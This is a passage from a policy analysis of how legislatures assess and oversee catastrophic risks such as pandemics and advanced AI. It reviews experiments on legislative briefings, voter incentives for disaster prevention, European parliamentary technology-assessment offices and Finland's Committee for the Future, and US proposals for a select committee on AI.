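Some experts doubt that a better list of risks is the answer. Scores for likelihood and impact look precise even when they are guesses, and officials may prepare only for the scenario described. The forecast of 100 deaths is an obvious example. The 2021 committee concluded that the scores could create false confidence. It thought the right response to increasingly unpredictable risks was "generalised resilience", the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever the cause. Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security, told the committee that listing specific dangers was worthwhile, but that preparing too narrowly for them could damage general resilience.

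Efficiency can do similar damage. A hospital that keeps only two days of supplies saves money, but many different events could stop its deliveries and leave it short. Spare stock, backup communications and staff who can change jobs quickly would help in most of those cases, including ones nobody has thought of.

The committee's example of a severe solar storm shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. The last truly extreme one hit in 1859. Britain would have about 12 hours' warning of another, but forecasters would know how bad it would be only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. Nobody can prevent a solar storm, so the best defence is being able to recover. But a storm could damage the electricity grid's large transformers, which might take months to repair. Planners only know that spare transformers would be useful because somebody studied solar storms in particular.

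General resilience also does little to prevent a disaster. Food reserves and trained volunteers would help people through an engineered pandemic, but they wouldn't stop a company from selling the DNA used to make the pathogen or a developer from releasing an unsafe AI model. For dangers that could kill millions before anyone responds, prevention deserves much of the money. Deciding how much still requires comparing dangers, even if only roughly.

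The 2021 committee's detailed proposals were more balanced than its slogan. It wanted most planning to start from consequences that many disasters share, with separate plans for a shorter list of very severe risks. It also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and a measure of how vulnerable the country was to each one. The Cabinet Office replied that it already used the effects of all its listed risks to set targets for general capabilities, and agreed to add scenarios where they would help. This is a sensible use of a list. A committee can ask what would happen if a forecast were wrong by a factor of ten, and whether the same hospitals, power supplies and staff would still be enough.

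General resilience by itself would be harder for a legislature to oversee, because a government can claim that almost any spending improves it. Published targets would help. Britain accepted seven NATO commitments on civil preparedness in 2016, and the 2026 committee wants the government to publish its performance against them regularly. Members could then see whether the country was getting better at keeping essential services running. They would still need a separate account of what the government was doing to prevent the worst disasters.

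## Would better-informed legislators act differently?

Legislators often know too little about technology, but that explains poor oversight only if they would act differently with more knowledge. Comparing members who were briefed with those who weren't can't settle this, because members who ask for a briefing on pandemics probably cared about pandemics already. If they later vote for more preparation, the briefing may not have influenced them. Several researchers have avoided this problem by choosing at random which politicians receive information.

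### Briefings that changed decisions

The most direct test in a legislature concerned bills to help military veterans. For *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) worked with a staffer for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in the lower house of an unnamed American state. The experiment covered 16 bills and 76 of the 99 representatives. Zelizer picked four bills at random for each representative, and the staffer explained them in a private meeting, using a one-page summary of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. One bill concerned students in military training, whose compulsory courses used up the credits their public scholarship allowed.

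Representatives cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5% of the bills that the staffer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others, so a short meeting increased cosponsorship by about two-thirds. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor as for the rest. Everyone had heard of the floor bills by then, so the meetings seem to have done more than remind representatives that the bills existed.

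One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the staffer pointed out. Representatives who heard about it were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards. The case also shows that outdated advice can mislead, since the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote and some representatives were apparently still acting on the old briefing.

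The experiment took place where information was likely to matter most. The legislature was part-time and had few staff, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. Few politicians also want to be seen opposing veterans. A one-page summary would probably do much less to change a senator's mind about export controls on AI.

A few years earlier, the same legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans as part of a wider reorganisation. In the next session, the typical representative's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills. Zelizer thinks members had relied on the committee for information. That explanation is plausible, though something else may have changed at the same time. It suggests that committees inform members about a subject as well as handling its bills.

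Who gives the briefing also matters. A year later, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran a similar experiment in the same chamber. The caucus staffer and a lobbyist for veterans' causes, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern there, gave the same information in person. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points, after an adjustment for the mix of bills, while the lobbyist's had no detectable effect. In three more experiments in another state, higher-education lobbyists emailed fact sheets to legislators and asked for supportive tweets, again with no detectable effect.

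The comparison involves only one staffer and one advocate, so their personalities could explain the difference. But it fits the earlier finding that congressional staff trust the support agencies more than outside groups. It is also a reason to employ advisers inside the legislature even when outsiders know just as much.

The evidence from Brazil covers many more politicians and measures what they did as well as what they endorsed. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities. They first tested whether 764 local officials, most of them mayors, wanted research. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then learn the result of a real study by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth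 about $36, and they gave up more for studies with large samples. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. On average, the officials did not favour results that confirmed what they already believed.

The researchers then tested whether information would change policy. At a convention in 2016, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on the evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors were not invited. Over the next two years, they asked local officials whether their cities sent such letters. About 32% of the uninvited mayors' cities did, and attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect averaged across all the invited mayors would have been much smaller.

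Mayors who could not run again because of term limits were as likely to attend as the others, and apparently as likely to adopt the letters, so the hope of re-election doesn't seem to explain the result. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also easy to adopt because they are cheap, bring in money, and can be introduced by a mayor without persuading a legislature. A member of Congress who learns that DNA sellers should screen their orders still has to win over a committee, two chambers and a president.

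### Evidence that divides people

Information had less effect when it conflicted with politicians' existing views. In November 2014, 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of those invited, took part in a set of survey experiments. Some councillors compared two schools using made-up numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents, which worked out to 84% satisfied at one school and 75% at the other. Others did the same for two road maintenance providers.

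When the suppliers had neutral names, such as "school A", about three-quarters of councillors picked the better one. The results changed when the labels showed which was public and which was private, a distinction that divides Danish politicians. Although the arithmetic was the same for everyone, between 84% and 98% of councillors whose political views most favoured the better supplier chose correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views most opposed it.

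Giving councillors more evidence did not help. In another experiment, they compared the success rates of public and private rehabilitation centres. Some saw one set of figures, while others saw three or five sets that all favoured the same centre. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. This was mainly because supporters who saw more evidence answered correctly more often, while opponents' accuracy hardly changed. When the public centre was better, the gap also seemed to grow, but chance could explain the increase.

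The survey used invented figures, and councillors lost nothing by answering incorrectly. In a real committee, an opponent or an adviser might point out the mistake. Still, the results suggest that sending legislators a longer report is a poor remedy when the subject already divides them.

Making politicians explain themselves may not help much either. In a later Danish experiment, requiring people to justify their answers reduced bias among members of the public, but politicians resisted this effect. Voters with a strong interest in politics responded best of all, so Christensen and Moynihan doubt that politics simply attracts people who argue this way. They suspect that the job itself makes politicians defend their positions, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

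Zelizer's briefings show a milder version of the same pattern. They mostly persuaded representatives who often supported the sponsor's other bills, and hardly moved the rest. By reducing uncertainty, the briefings helped representatives act on the preferences they already had, which slightly widened the divide between the two sides. In a separate experiment, however, group discussions appeared to make support for bills less partisan, which is a reason to brief members of both parties together.

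In the United States Congress, the parties rarely cite the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year Congress.

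Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. Many papers were cited only once and so couldn't be shared, but even allowing for this, the expected share was 12% to 13% if party made no difference. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, both parties had cited 31%, compared with an expected 59%. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) later put the overall share at 6.7%, still less than half the share expected by chance.

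The parties work on different subjects, but that explains only part of the gap. Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap in the research they cited. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains and loses income, while a right-leaning one cited research on jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers in total and had only one in common. Even if all 62 papers are sound, a legislator who read only one of the documents would miss the research on either income or jobs.

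Citations are an imperfect measure of what legislators know. Many of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the figures partly reflect whom the majority invited. A citation also doesn't show that any member read the paper or changed their mind because of it. But if members choose witnesses to support a position they already hold, access to more experts will mainly widen their choice of witnesses.

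### What voters reward

The rival explanation is that legislators, however well informed, neglect prevention because it gains them little. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending included both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood protection.

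Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but only when it was paid to individuals. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Neither spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, nor spending on preparedness won detectable votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

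Preparedness nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Measures such as flood walls also reduce damage in later cycles. After allowing for wear and for future savings being worth less today, they estimated a total saving of about $15 for each dollar.

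That figure is the average for past projects. The government probably did the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would save less. The calculation also relies on recorded damage from many storms and floods, and there is no such record for engineered pandemics. But if voters ignore protection against floods, which they have seen, they are unlikely to reward protection against something that has never happened.

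Gilens, Mendelberg and Short disagree that voters are indifferent to disaster prevention in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Another survey two years later, when Covid-19 was less prominent, produced similar results.

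Respondents also judged imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Because it is easy to support prevention in a survey, the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums from 1990 to 2022 in which state legislatures put measures specifically for disaster preparedness to voters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that state legislatures put to voters in general elections over a similar period.

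Both studies could be right. The survey told people exactly what each governor had spent, and a referendum puts the project on the ballot paper. Most voters never hear that a president paid for stronger flood walls, but they do notice a relief payment. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether this explains their result. If it does, voters want prevention but can't tell who provided it. Politicians would still have the same weak incentive to fund prevention, but publicity could strengthen it.

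Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research from 2022, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness. A legislator with this mistaken belief would see little reason to prepare or to tell voters about it.

Legislators may also not know what their voters think, which an opinion poll might tell them but virologists and engineers can't. In 2008, researchers asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. The results affected their votes because they learned what their voters would reward.

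### Why members avoid the work

Intelligence oversight shows how weak incentives can keep legislators from developing expertise. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that few members of Congress put much effort into it because it does little to help them get reelected. Most voters care more about other things, and few domestic interest groups follow the subject. Secrecy keeps members from talking about most of their good work and outsiders from raising the alarm.

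Learning the subject takes years, but the House limits most members to about eight years on its intelligence committee in any twelve-year period. The Senate dropped a similar limit in 2004. Zegart largely blames Congress for the resulting lack of expertise. Better staff would help a member who wanted to investigate, but would not give a member a reason to investigate.

Short terms are another common explanation. House members face voters every two years, while a better system for detecting outbreaks might take five years to build and fifty to prove useful. But Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward disaster preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, which suggests that voters don't overlook preparedness only because its benefits come under a later president. Relief in the final year before an election also didn't win noticeably more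 votes than relief over three years. Longer terms might therefore achieve little unless voters could also see what their representatives had prevented.

Polarisation gives members a reason to ignore good evidence even when they understand it. A Republican who supports a Democrat's bill on AI testing may help the country but also gives the other party a success to campaign on. AI has been less partisan than many subjects, but that could change. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It starts from the premise that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, but that later events raised doubts about whether that would last. If the parties do take sides, evidence that persuades members of both today may later persuade members of only one.

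Industry money could also make members reluctant to act. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, complains that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and set up political action committees to raise and spend money on elections. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Massie wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

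It is hard to prove that donations change how legislators act, because companies often give money to politicians who already agree with them. The experiments by Camp and colleagues offer some reassurance about the facts lobbyists provide, but they involved a veterans' advocate and representatives of colleges, and no campaign donations. Many AI companies now say they want regulation, so their money may have more influence on which law passes than on whether one passes. A legislator would need technical knowledge to notice that a company's own models already passed the safety test it preferred.

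### Telling the two explanations apart

If legislators struggle with oversight mainly because they lack knowledge, good advice should change their decisions even when voters' demands stay the same. If the main problem is incentives, legislators should become more active when voters start to care, even with the same advisers.

The experiments support the first prediction for small, inexpensive decisions on which nobody has taken a firm side. They provide much less evidence about large decisions, because no researcher has randomly briefed members of Congress on a catastrophic risk and then tracked how they voted on an expensive bill to reduce it. Past cases are mixed. Knowledge was not enough when Congress kept funding the Strategic Defense Initiative after OTA's warnings, or when Britain ranked a pandemic near the top of its risks but did not prepare properly for it. But it could have made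 a difference to the virtual border fence, because a committee that understood test results might have asked Boeing for them.

Voters' concern about AI became much harder for politicians to ignore in 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported on in December, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems, 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become a major issue "all over the country" in the midterm elections.

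Members responded quickly. House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer joined Republican Nathaniel Moran to launch the first congressional caucus focused on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin called for a joint committee on AI safety. Congress had not rebuilt its technical staff in the meantime, and GAO was shrinking. This suggests that public concern can shift members' attention within months, while recruiting and training specialists takes years.

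The comparison can't fully separate the effect of better information from that of voter pressure, because legislators learned about AI from the same news that worried voters. Some members may have acted because they understood the danger better, not because they feared losing votes. The response so far is also modest, since a caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor. A voter who wants "guardrails" may not support any particular one.

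Members who want to act still have to decide what to do. *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (Axios, March 2026) described an anonymous poll of the Ohio legislature. Most of the 40 members who responded used AI in their own work, but there was little agreement on how to regulate it or who should do so. The respondents were fewer than a third of the 132 members and may have been unusually interested in the subject. If so, the others are probably no more certain. Incentives can persuade a legislator to support a bill on AI and pathogens, but they don't help the legislator judge whether its testing requirement would catch a dangerous model.

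A better test would combine the methods used in New Mexico and in the legislature Zelizer studied. Researchers could randomly give some legislators a technical briefing on AI safeguards, some a poll of their own district, some both and some neither. The problem would be mostly incentives if the poll alone increased support for safeguards, and mostly knowledge if the briefing alone did. Specialists should also judge the amendments each group proposed, because counting supporters would not show their quality.

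Public concern may fade before Congress is ready to act on it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Congress provided $3.6 billion for flood protection. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall, and some people may have stopped worrying because repairs were under way. But if a legislature waits for public alarm before hiring specialists, the alarm may have passed by the time the specialists are ready to help.

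## How do other parliaments organise technical advice and long-term scrutiny?

Specialists take years to recruit and train, so a legislature that wants their help in a crisis has to employ them beforehand, as many European parliaments do. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) belongs to EPTA, a European network of 25 organisations that advise legislatures on new technologies, according to POST's *international work*. Five of the best-known bodies divide the work between politicians and experts in different ways.

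| Body | Who directs it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| POST, Britain | Its head, with advice from a board of MPs, peers, scientists and officials | Parliamentary staff and visiting PhD students |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) | A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament | An outside research institute under contract |
| Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), France | Members of both chambers | The same members, with staff |
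| Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), European Parliament | Members of the European Parliament | Mostly outside researchers |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | Its 17 MPs | The MPs, with four clerks and outside experts |

### Britain's small office

The UK Parliament's science and technology office, POST, has worked for both Houses since 1989. Its 13 permanent staff produce about 30 main briefings a year, according to Bennett's *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026). Bennett runs the office, which makes Bennett a better source on how it works than on how effective it is.

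Members, parliamentary staff and POST's board can suggest subjects. POST favours those that would help Parliament do its job, will matter soon and suit POST's slower, deeper kind of research. The board discusses the choices every three months. According to POST's *About our board*, the board has five MPs from three parties, including the chair of the Commons science committee.

For most briefings, a PhD student then spends 13 weeks researching and writing under a POST supervisor. The student reads the main research, interviews up to 15 people and writes no more than 3,600 words, plus a summary for members who will read only that. Two colleagues in Parliament check the draft for bias. Outside experts, the board and the government department concerned also review it. The briefing gives no conclusions or recommendations.

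About 30 students work at POST each year, paid by outside research bodies. Together they do the work of seven or eight full-time staff, almost doubling POST's permanent research team of eight. This brings trained scientists into Parliament cheaply, but each leaves after three months. POST usually answers questions only about its recent briefings, because such a small team can't keep up with every field. Eight academics also work in Parliament three days a week while keeping their university jobs, on subjects including AI and national security.

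POST's total cost is hard to determine because Parliament pays for its offices, computers and training centrally. An old entry in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* put POST's direct costs at about £500,000 a year, when it had six specialists.

POST's research appeared in 54 debates, committee reports and library briefings between January and July 2025. Three members cited it in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Committees also use POST's facts to support recommendations, to which the government has to reply. But Bennett's count of citations doesn't show whether the research changed the law, and a member who cites a POST briefing may have held the same opinion before reading it. A more basic benefit may be that members of different parties start from the same document, which rarely happens in the US Congress.

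### Germany's outside institute

Members of the German Bundestag proposed a technology assessment office in April 1973, the year after Congress created OTA, but TAB did not open until 1990, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. The Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025) explains that parliamentary rules let the research committee hire an outside scientific institution to run the office. The committee has used the same one, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), ever since. In 2023 it voted unanimously to renew the contract until August 2028. TAB then had ten researchers and a budget of about €2.6 million a year, which also paid for partner institutes and outside experts, according to KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023).

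Each parliamentary group in the Bundestag sends one member to a panel that meets monthly to supervise TAB. The panel prepares every decision, from choosing a subject to accepting the finished report, and works by consensus. TAB's head, Armin Grunwald, thinks a clear division of roles, in which politicians choose the question and researchers answer it, has been central to its success.

The division between politicians and researchers isn't complete, because the politicians also have to accept the report. A party could hold up a report it disliked, and researchers who expected that might soften their findings. TAB's 2025 study of nuclear fusion still concluded that fusion had no prospect of making a relevant contribution to Germany's climate targets.

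In 2024 and 2025, TAB completed eight full studies, six shorter ones and 18 brief profiles of new developments, according to its activity report (TAB (2026)). It recently introduced the shorter studies to answer urgent questions faster. One was on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. It examined gaps in the law and possible responses by the government, technology companies and civil society, and TAB presented it to the research committee in December 2025. TAB reports no resulting change in the law, though it would have been early for one.

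TAB's clearest influence has been on officials. Its study of recycled materials contributed to talks between ministries on a national strategy for reusing raw materials, and its study of cyberattacks on the food supply led to discussions with federal and state agencies. TAB also tracks downloads, but acknowledges that these can't show how closely people read its work.

In the same two years, the Bundestag commissioned a study of how AI and biotechnology together might help spread biological weapons. The study covers the security risks of research in these fields and how regulation and international cooperation could reduce them. This is close to the example of an AI model that helps someone design a pathogen. One team has to consider the biology, the AI and the rules together, which no GAO technology assessment appears to do. TAB was still working on the study in May 2026, so it is too early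 to judge the result.

### France and the European Parliament

In France, politicians write the reports themselves through OPECST, a joint office of the National Assembly and the Senate. One or more of its members lead each study, question the experts and sign the report, with help from staff.

French members write the reports themselves, which helps parliament absorb the advice, because someone who has spent months on a subject can then speak and vote on it. A British MP might only read POST's summary. However, French members have to fit the research around their other work, and few are specialists. Readers may also trust a report less if they know its author's party.

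At the European Parliament, the members of STOA choose the subjects and outside researchers do most of the studies. The institute that runs TAB is a leading member of one group of contractors that advises STOA, according to On Think Tanks' *Institut für Technikfolgenabschätzung und Systemanalyse*. It also helps to write the regular reports on future developments that Austria's parliament receives, such as *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Gudowsky-Blatakes and colleagues, 2025).

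One German institute helps advise three parliaments. Sharing experts makes sense, especially for a small country that couldn't employ a specialist in every field. But if the institute overlooks a danger, all three parliaments may too.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's Committee for the Future is a permanent committee of MPs that does not handle ordinary bills. Two professors who had entered parliament did the most to create it. Martti Tiuri thought MPs were too busy to keep up with science. Eero Paloheimo, an environmentalist, had become an MP mainly to fight short-term thinking. By 1992 he had persuaded 167 of the 200 MPs to sign a motion for a parliamentary body on the future.

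Finland's parliament asked the government for a report on the country's long-term future, and in 1993 set up a temporary committee to reply. Senior officials and politicians had objected that existing committees could do the work and that a new one might interfere with them. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had just pushed Finland's export economy into its worst recession, which made leaders more willing to plan ahead. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000, against the advice of its constitutional law committee. This history comes from *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a comparison of future committees around the world.

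The exchange with the government still happens once every four-year term. The prime minister and cabinet choose a broad theme, such as an ageing population or the future of work, and the government publishes a report on it. The committee has usually discussed the theme with the prime minister's office beforehand. It hears dozens of experts and writes a reply about as long as the report. The reply can include resolutions asking the government to act. If the full parliament approves them, the government reports every year on what it has done. The resolutions stay in force after an election until the committee ends them.

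That last rule avoids a problem in the House of Lords, where temporary committees on extreme risks disband and leave nobody to follow up their recommendations. But *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) found that the Finnish resolutions are often so general that several ministries share responsibility for them and progress is hard to check. The reply also tends to arrive at the end of the term, when MPs are busy with other things. The Committee for the Future (2011) had already proposed that the government publish its report earlier, to leave time for a proper debate.

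The committee spends most of its time on projects it chooses itself. Between 2000 and 2018 it published 76 reports, on subjects from nanotechnology to local democracy, with a research budget of only about €70,000 a year. Its meetings resemble academic seminars more than party contests. In April 2021 it invited two characters generated by GPT-3, an early language model, to discuss the United Nations' development goals.

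Finland's Committee for the Future has little to do with legislation. It sent 82 written statements to other committees between 2000 and 2018, and only one was about a bill. Committee members told Koskimaa and Raunio that they had joined to learn about long-term subjects without the usual party fights, not to gain political influence.

### What the Finnish committee has changed

Most of the evidence for the committee's influence comes from interviews. People who had worked in or with it believed that some of its ideas, such as those on welfare reform and digital education, had later appeared in government programmes. They thought its reports had more readers in the ministries than in parliament, which would be useful because ministries draft most policy. But they also said some very good reports had no effect.

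The committee may also influence future leaders. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the 2020 study had been members. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said that his two terms on the committee had changed his political priorities. Another, Juha Sipilä, started policies on subjects he had worked on there. However, ambitious MPs may have chosen to join, and nobody knows what these prime ministers would have done without that experience.

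Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, provide better evidence. They measured how often MPs talked about the future in parliamentary debates, and compared members before, during and after their time on the committee. Committee members said about one more future-focused sentence in every 300 than other MPs did, or one more every ten speeches if a typical speech has 30 sentences.

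Following the same MPs over time deals with much of the problem that those who care about the future are more likely to join, but not all of it, because an MP might join just as their interest was growing. The effect is real but small, and it concerns what members say, so they could talk about pandemics more often and still vote for the same budget.

Finland also has a wider network of ministries, researchers and companies that study the future, which makes it hard to tell what the committee itself contributes. Solidarity Action Network's *Towards Long Term Governance* cites a 2022 OECD finding that even this network has limited influence on decisions. Its influence is weakest on policies that involve several ministries, which the committee was supposed to help with. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024), in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, conclude that such a committee is "not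 a 'magic lever'", but think it can bring in more experts, make the government explain its long-term plans and involve the public.

### Who copied it

By 2023, seven other legislatures had similar committees: those of Austria, Brazil, Chile, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay. Estonia and South Korea instead had research centres attached to their parliaments. The committees now hold a world summit, and Chile's Senate hosted the third in January 2025, according to Agora's *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future*.

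Parliamentary bodies for technical advice and long-term scrutiny mostly choose their own subjects, invite experts and publish reports, and few of them threaten anyone's power. In South Korea, two speakers of the National Assembly wanted a full committee, but other members and the finance ministry opposed it, and a research centre was the compromise. Estonia's centre involves about a third of MPs in its projects, though only around a tenth take an active interest.

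The Bundestag twice rejected a committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them. American committees defended their share of homeland security oversight for the same reason.

Bodies with more power have been short-lived. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could comment on bills and delay them. Senior members resented this, and when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006 they did not appoint another. Hungary created an ombudsman with similar powers in 2008, then merged the post into a more general office in 2012, two years after the Fidesz party won a landslide.

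*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* presents this as a trade-off in which a body can have influence or last a long time, but probably not both. The pattern fits, but there are very few cases. Israel's commissioner also depended heavily on one politician, who retired in the same year. Argentina's future commission could only advise, yet it lasted just a few months in 2019, so even a weak body needs enough support from members to survive.

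### Why they outlasted OTA

POST and TAB have each survived several changes of government. Their low cost helps but can't fully explain this, because OTA also cost little compared with the rest of Congress, and its small size made it easier to abolish. POST was in a weaker position at first because it relied partly on donations. In 2000, both Houses decided to make it permanent and fund it themselves, according to the encyclopedia article *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*.

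Cross-party control also doesn't clearly distinguish the offices that survived from OTA, whose board had equal numbers from both parties. But TAB involves every parliamentary group in choosing its subjects, and opposition groups have a stake in work they may need later. TAB's contract runs past elections. When Germany held an early election in 2025, the supervising group stopped meeting until September, but TAB continued working on subjects that members had chosen by July 2024.

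POST's briefings go to every member, which gives it an advantage over OTA, whose work went mainly to committee leaders. POST reported in a presentation that 90% of 52 randomly chosen British parliamentarians surveyed in 2009 used it to prepare for debates. The survey is old and small, but closing an office with that many users would be awkward.

The European bodies are also cautious about making recommendations. POST makes none, and the Finnish committee rarely makes explicit ones in its own projects. OTA was almost as cautious and only set out options, but it did so for a weapons programme that a president had personally championed. The European bodies seldom take on anything similar. None of TAB's 14 completed studies in 2024 and 2025 was about a weapon. Its new study of military quantum technology covers possible uses and arms control, which is useful background for a defence committee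 but doesn't assess whether a particular programme deserves its budget.

They don't compare catastrophic risks either. TAB comes closest with its Resilience Radar, which examines three essential systems at a time. It began with energy, food and transport, then moved on to education and research, health, and water. Examining whole systems reveals weaknesses that could leave them vulnerable to several threats, and cyberattacks came up in nearly all of these reports. The Lords committees in Britain wanted something similar. But each system has its own report, and nobody has to decide whether the next €100 million would do more good in hospitals or in the electricity grid.

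### Would they work in Congress?

The European record doesn't apply directly to the United States. In most parliamentary systems, the government controls a majority, writes most of the bills that pass and expects its MPs to vote with their party. A British MP who learns from POST that DNA sellers should screen their orders can question a minister, but usually can't change the law without the government's support. A member of Congress has more options, including amending a bill or persuading a committee to withhold an agency's money. The same briefing could therefore have more effect in Washington.

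Technical advice could have less effect in the US Congress than in a parliament. A British government that accepts the advice can normally pass the whole plan with its own majority, while a member of Congress would have to get it through several committees in each chamber. In a parliamentary system, one convinced minister can do more than a dozen convinced backbenchers, which may be why the Finnish committee's reports can matter even if few MPs read them.

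A legislature's power over spending also affects whether its advisory office survives. British MPs can't move money from one weapon to another, so a critical briefing from POST wouldn't put a contractor's income at immediate risk. Congress can cancel a weapon, so advisers who tell it that a missile shield won't work give the Pentagon, the contractors and their supporters in Congress a reason to attack them, as OTA found. POST and TAB may have lasted partly because their parliaments ask them less politically dangerous questions. Their record shows that a small office can supply sound advice for more than 30 years, but not that it would survive if its advice regularly threatened large budgets.

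One part of the Finnish model would be easier for Congress to adopt. In Finland, a particular committee has to answer the government's report, and the committee's requests remain in force after the next election. Congress has already required the executive to assess catastrophic risks, and received the results in 2024, but no committee had to respond. An American version would need an agreement between the chambers or a new law, since one Congress can't easily bind the next. The committee would not need power over other committees' bills, which existing committees usually resist.

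## Which new institutions have been proposed, and what would each fix?

Most current proposals would give AI its own committee. Others would bring in outside experts, some for a year or two and some permanently. To improve oversight, a new body has to change what legislators know, who is responsible for a threat, what information Congress receives, or what members gain by acting on it.

### A committee for AI

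In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, who had led the House task force on AI, was pushing for a House select committee. He told Axios that existing committees were resisting because they thought it would take their jurisdiction. Obernolte said he didn't want to take it, and didn't mind if the new committee's bills went to two or three existing committees afterwards, because he only wanted "a nucleus to get it launched". The House did not create the committee.

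Under his version, a bill on AI and pathogens would start with members who had heard from a virologist and an engineer together, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee could still block it by not acting on it.

In autumn 2026, senators began calling for a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted it to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona gave more detail in a letter to both party leaders, which his office summarised in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. His committee would have members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to recommend legislation. It would also have to examine jobs, children, privacy, elections and energy use, so it might devote only one of dozens of hearings to engineered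 pathogens.

On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, suggesting a select committee with "power and resources" to complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He did not specify its powers. He also hoped it would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust", a goal unlikely to appeal to Republicans.

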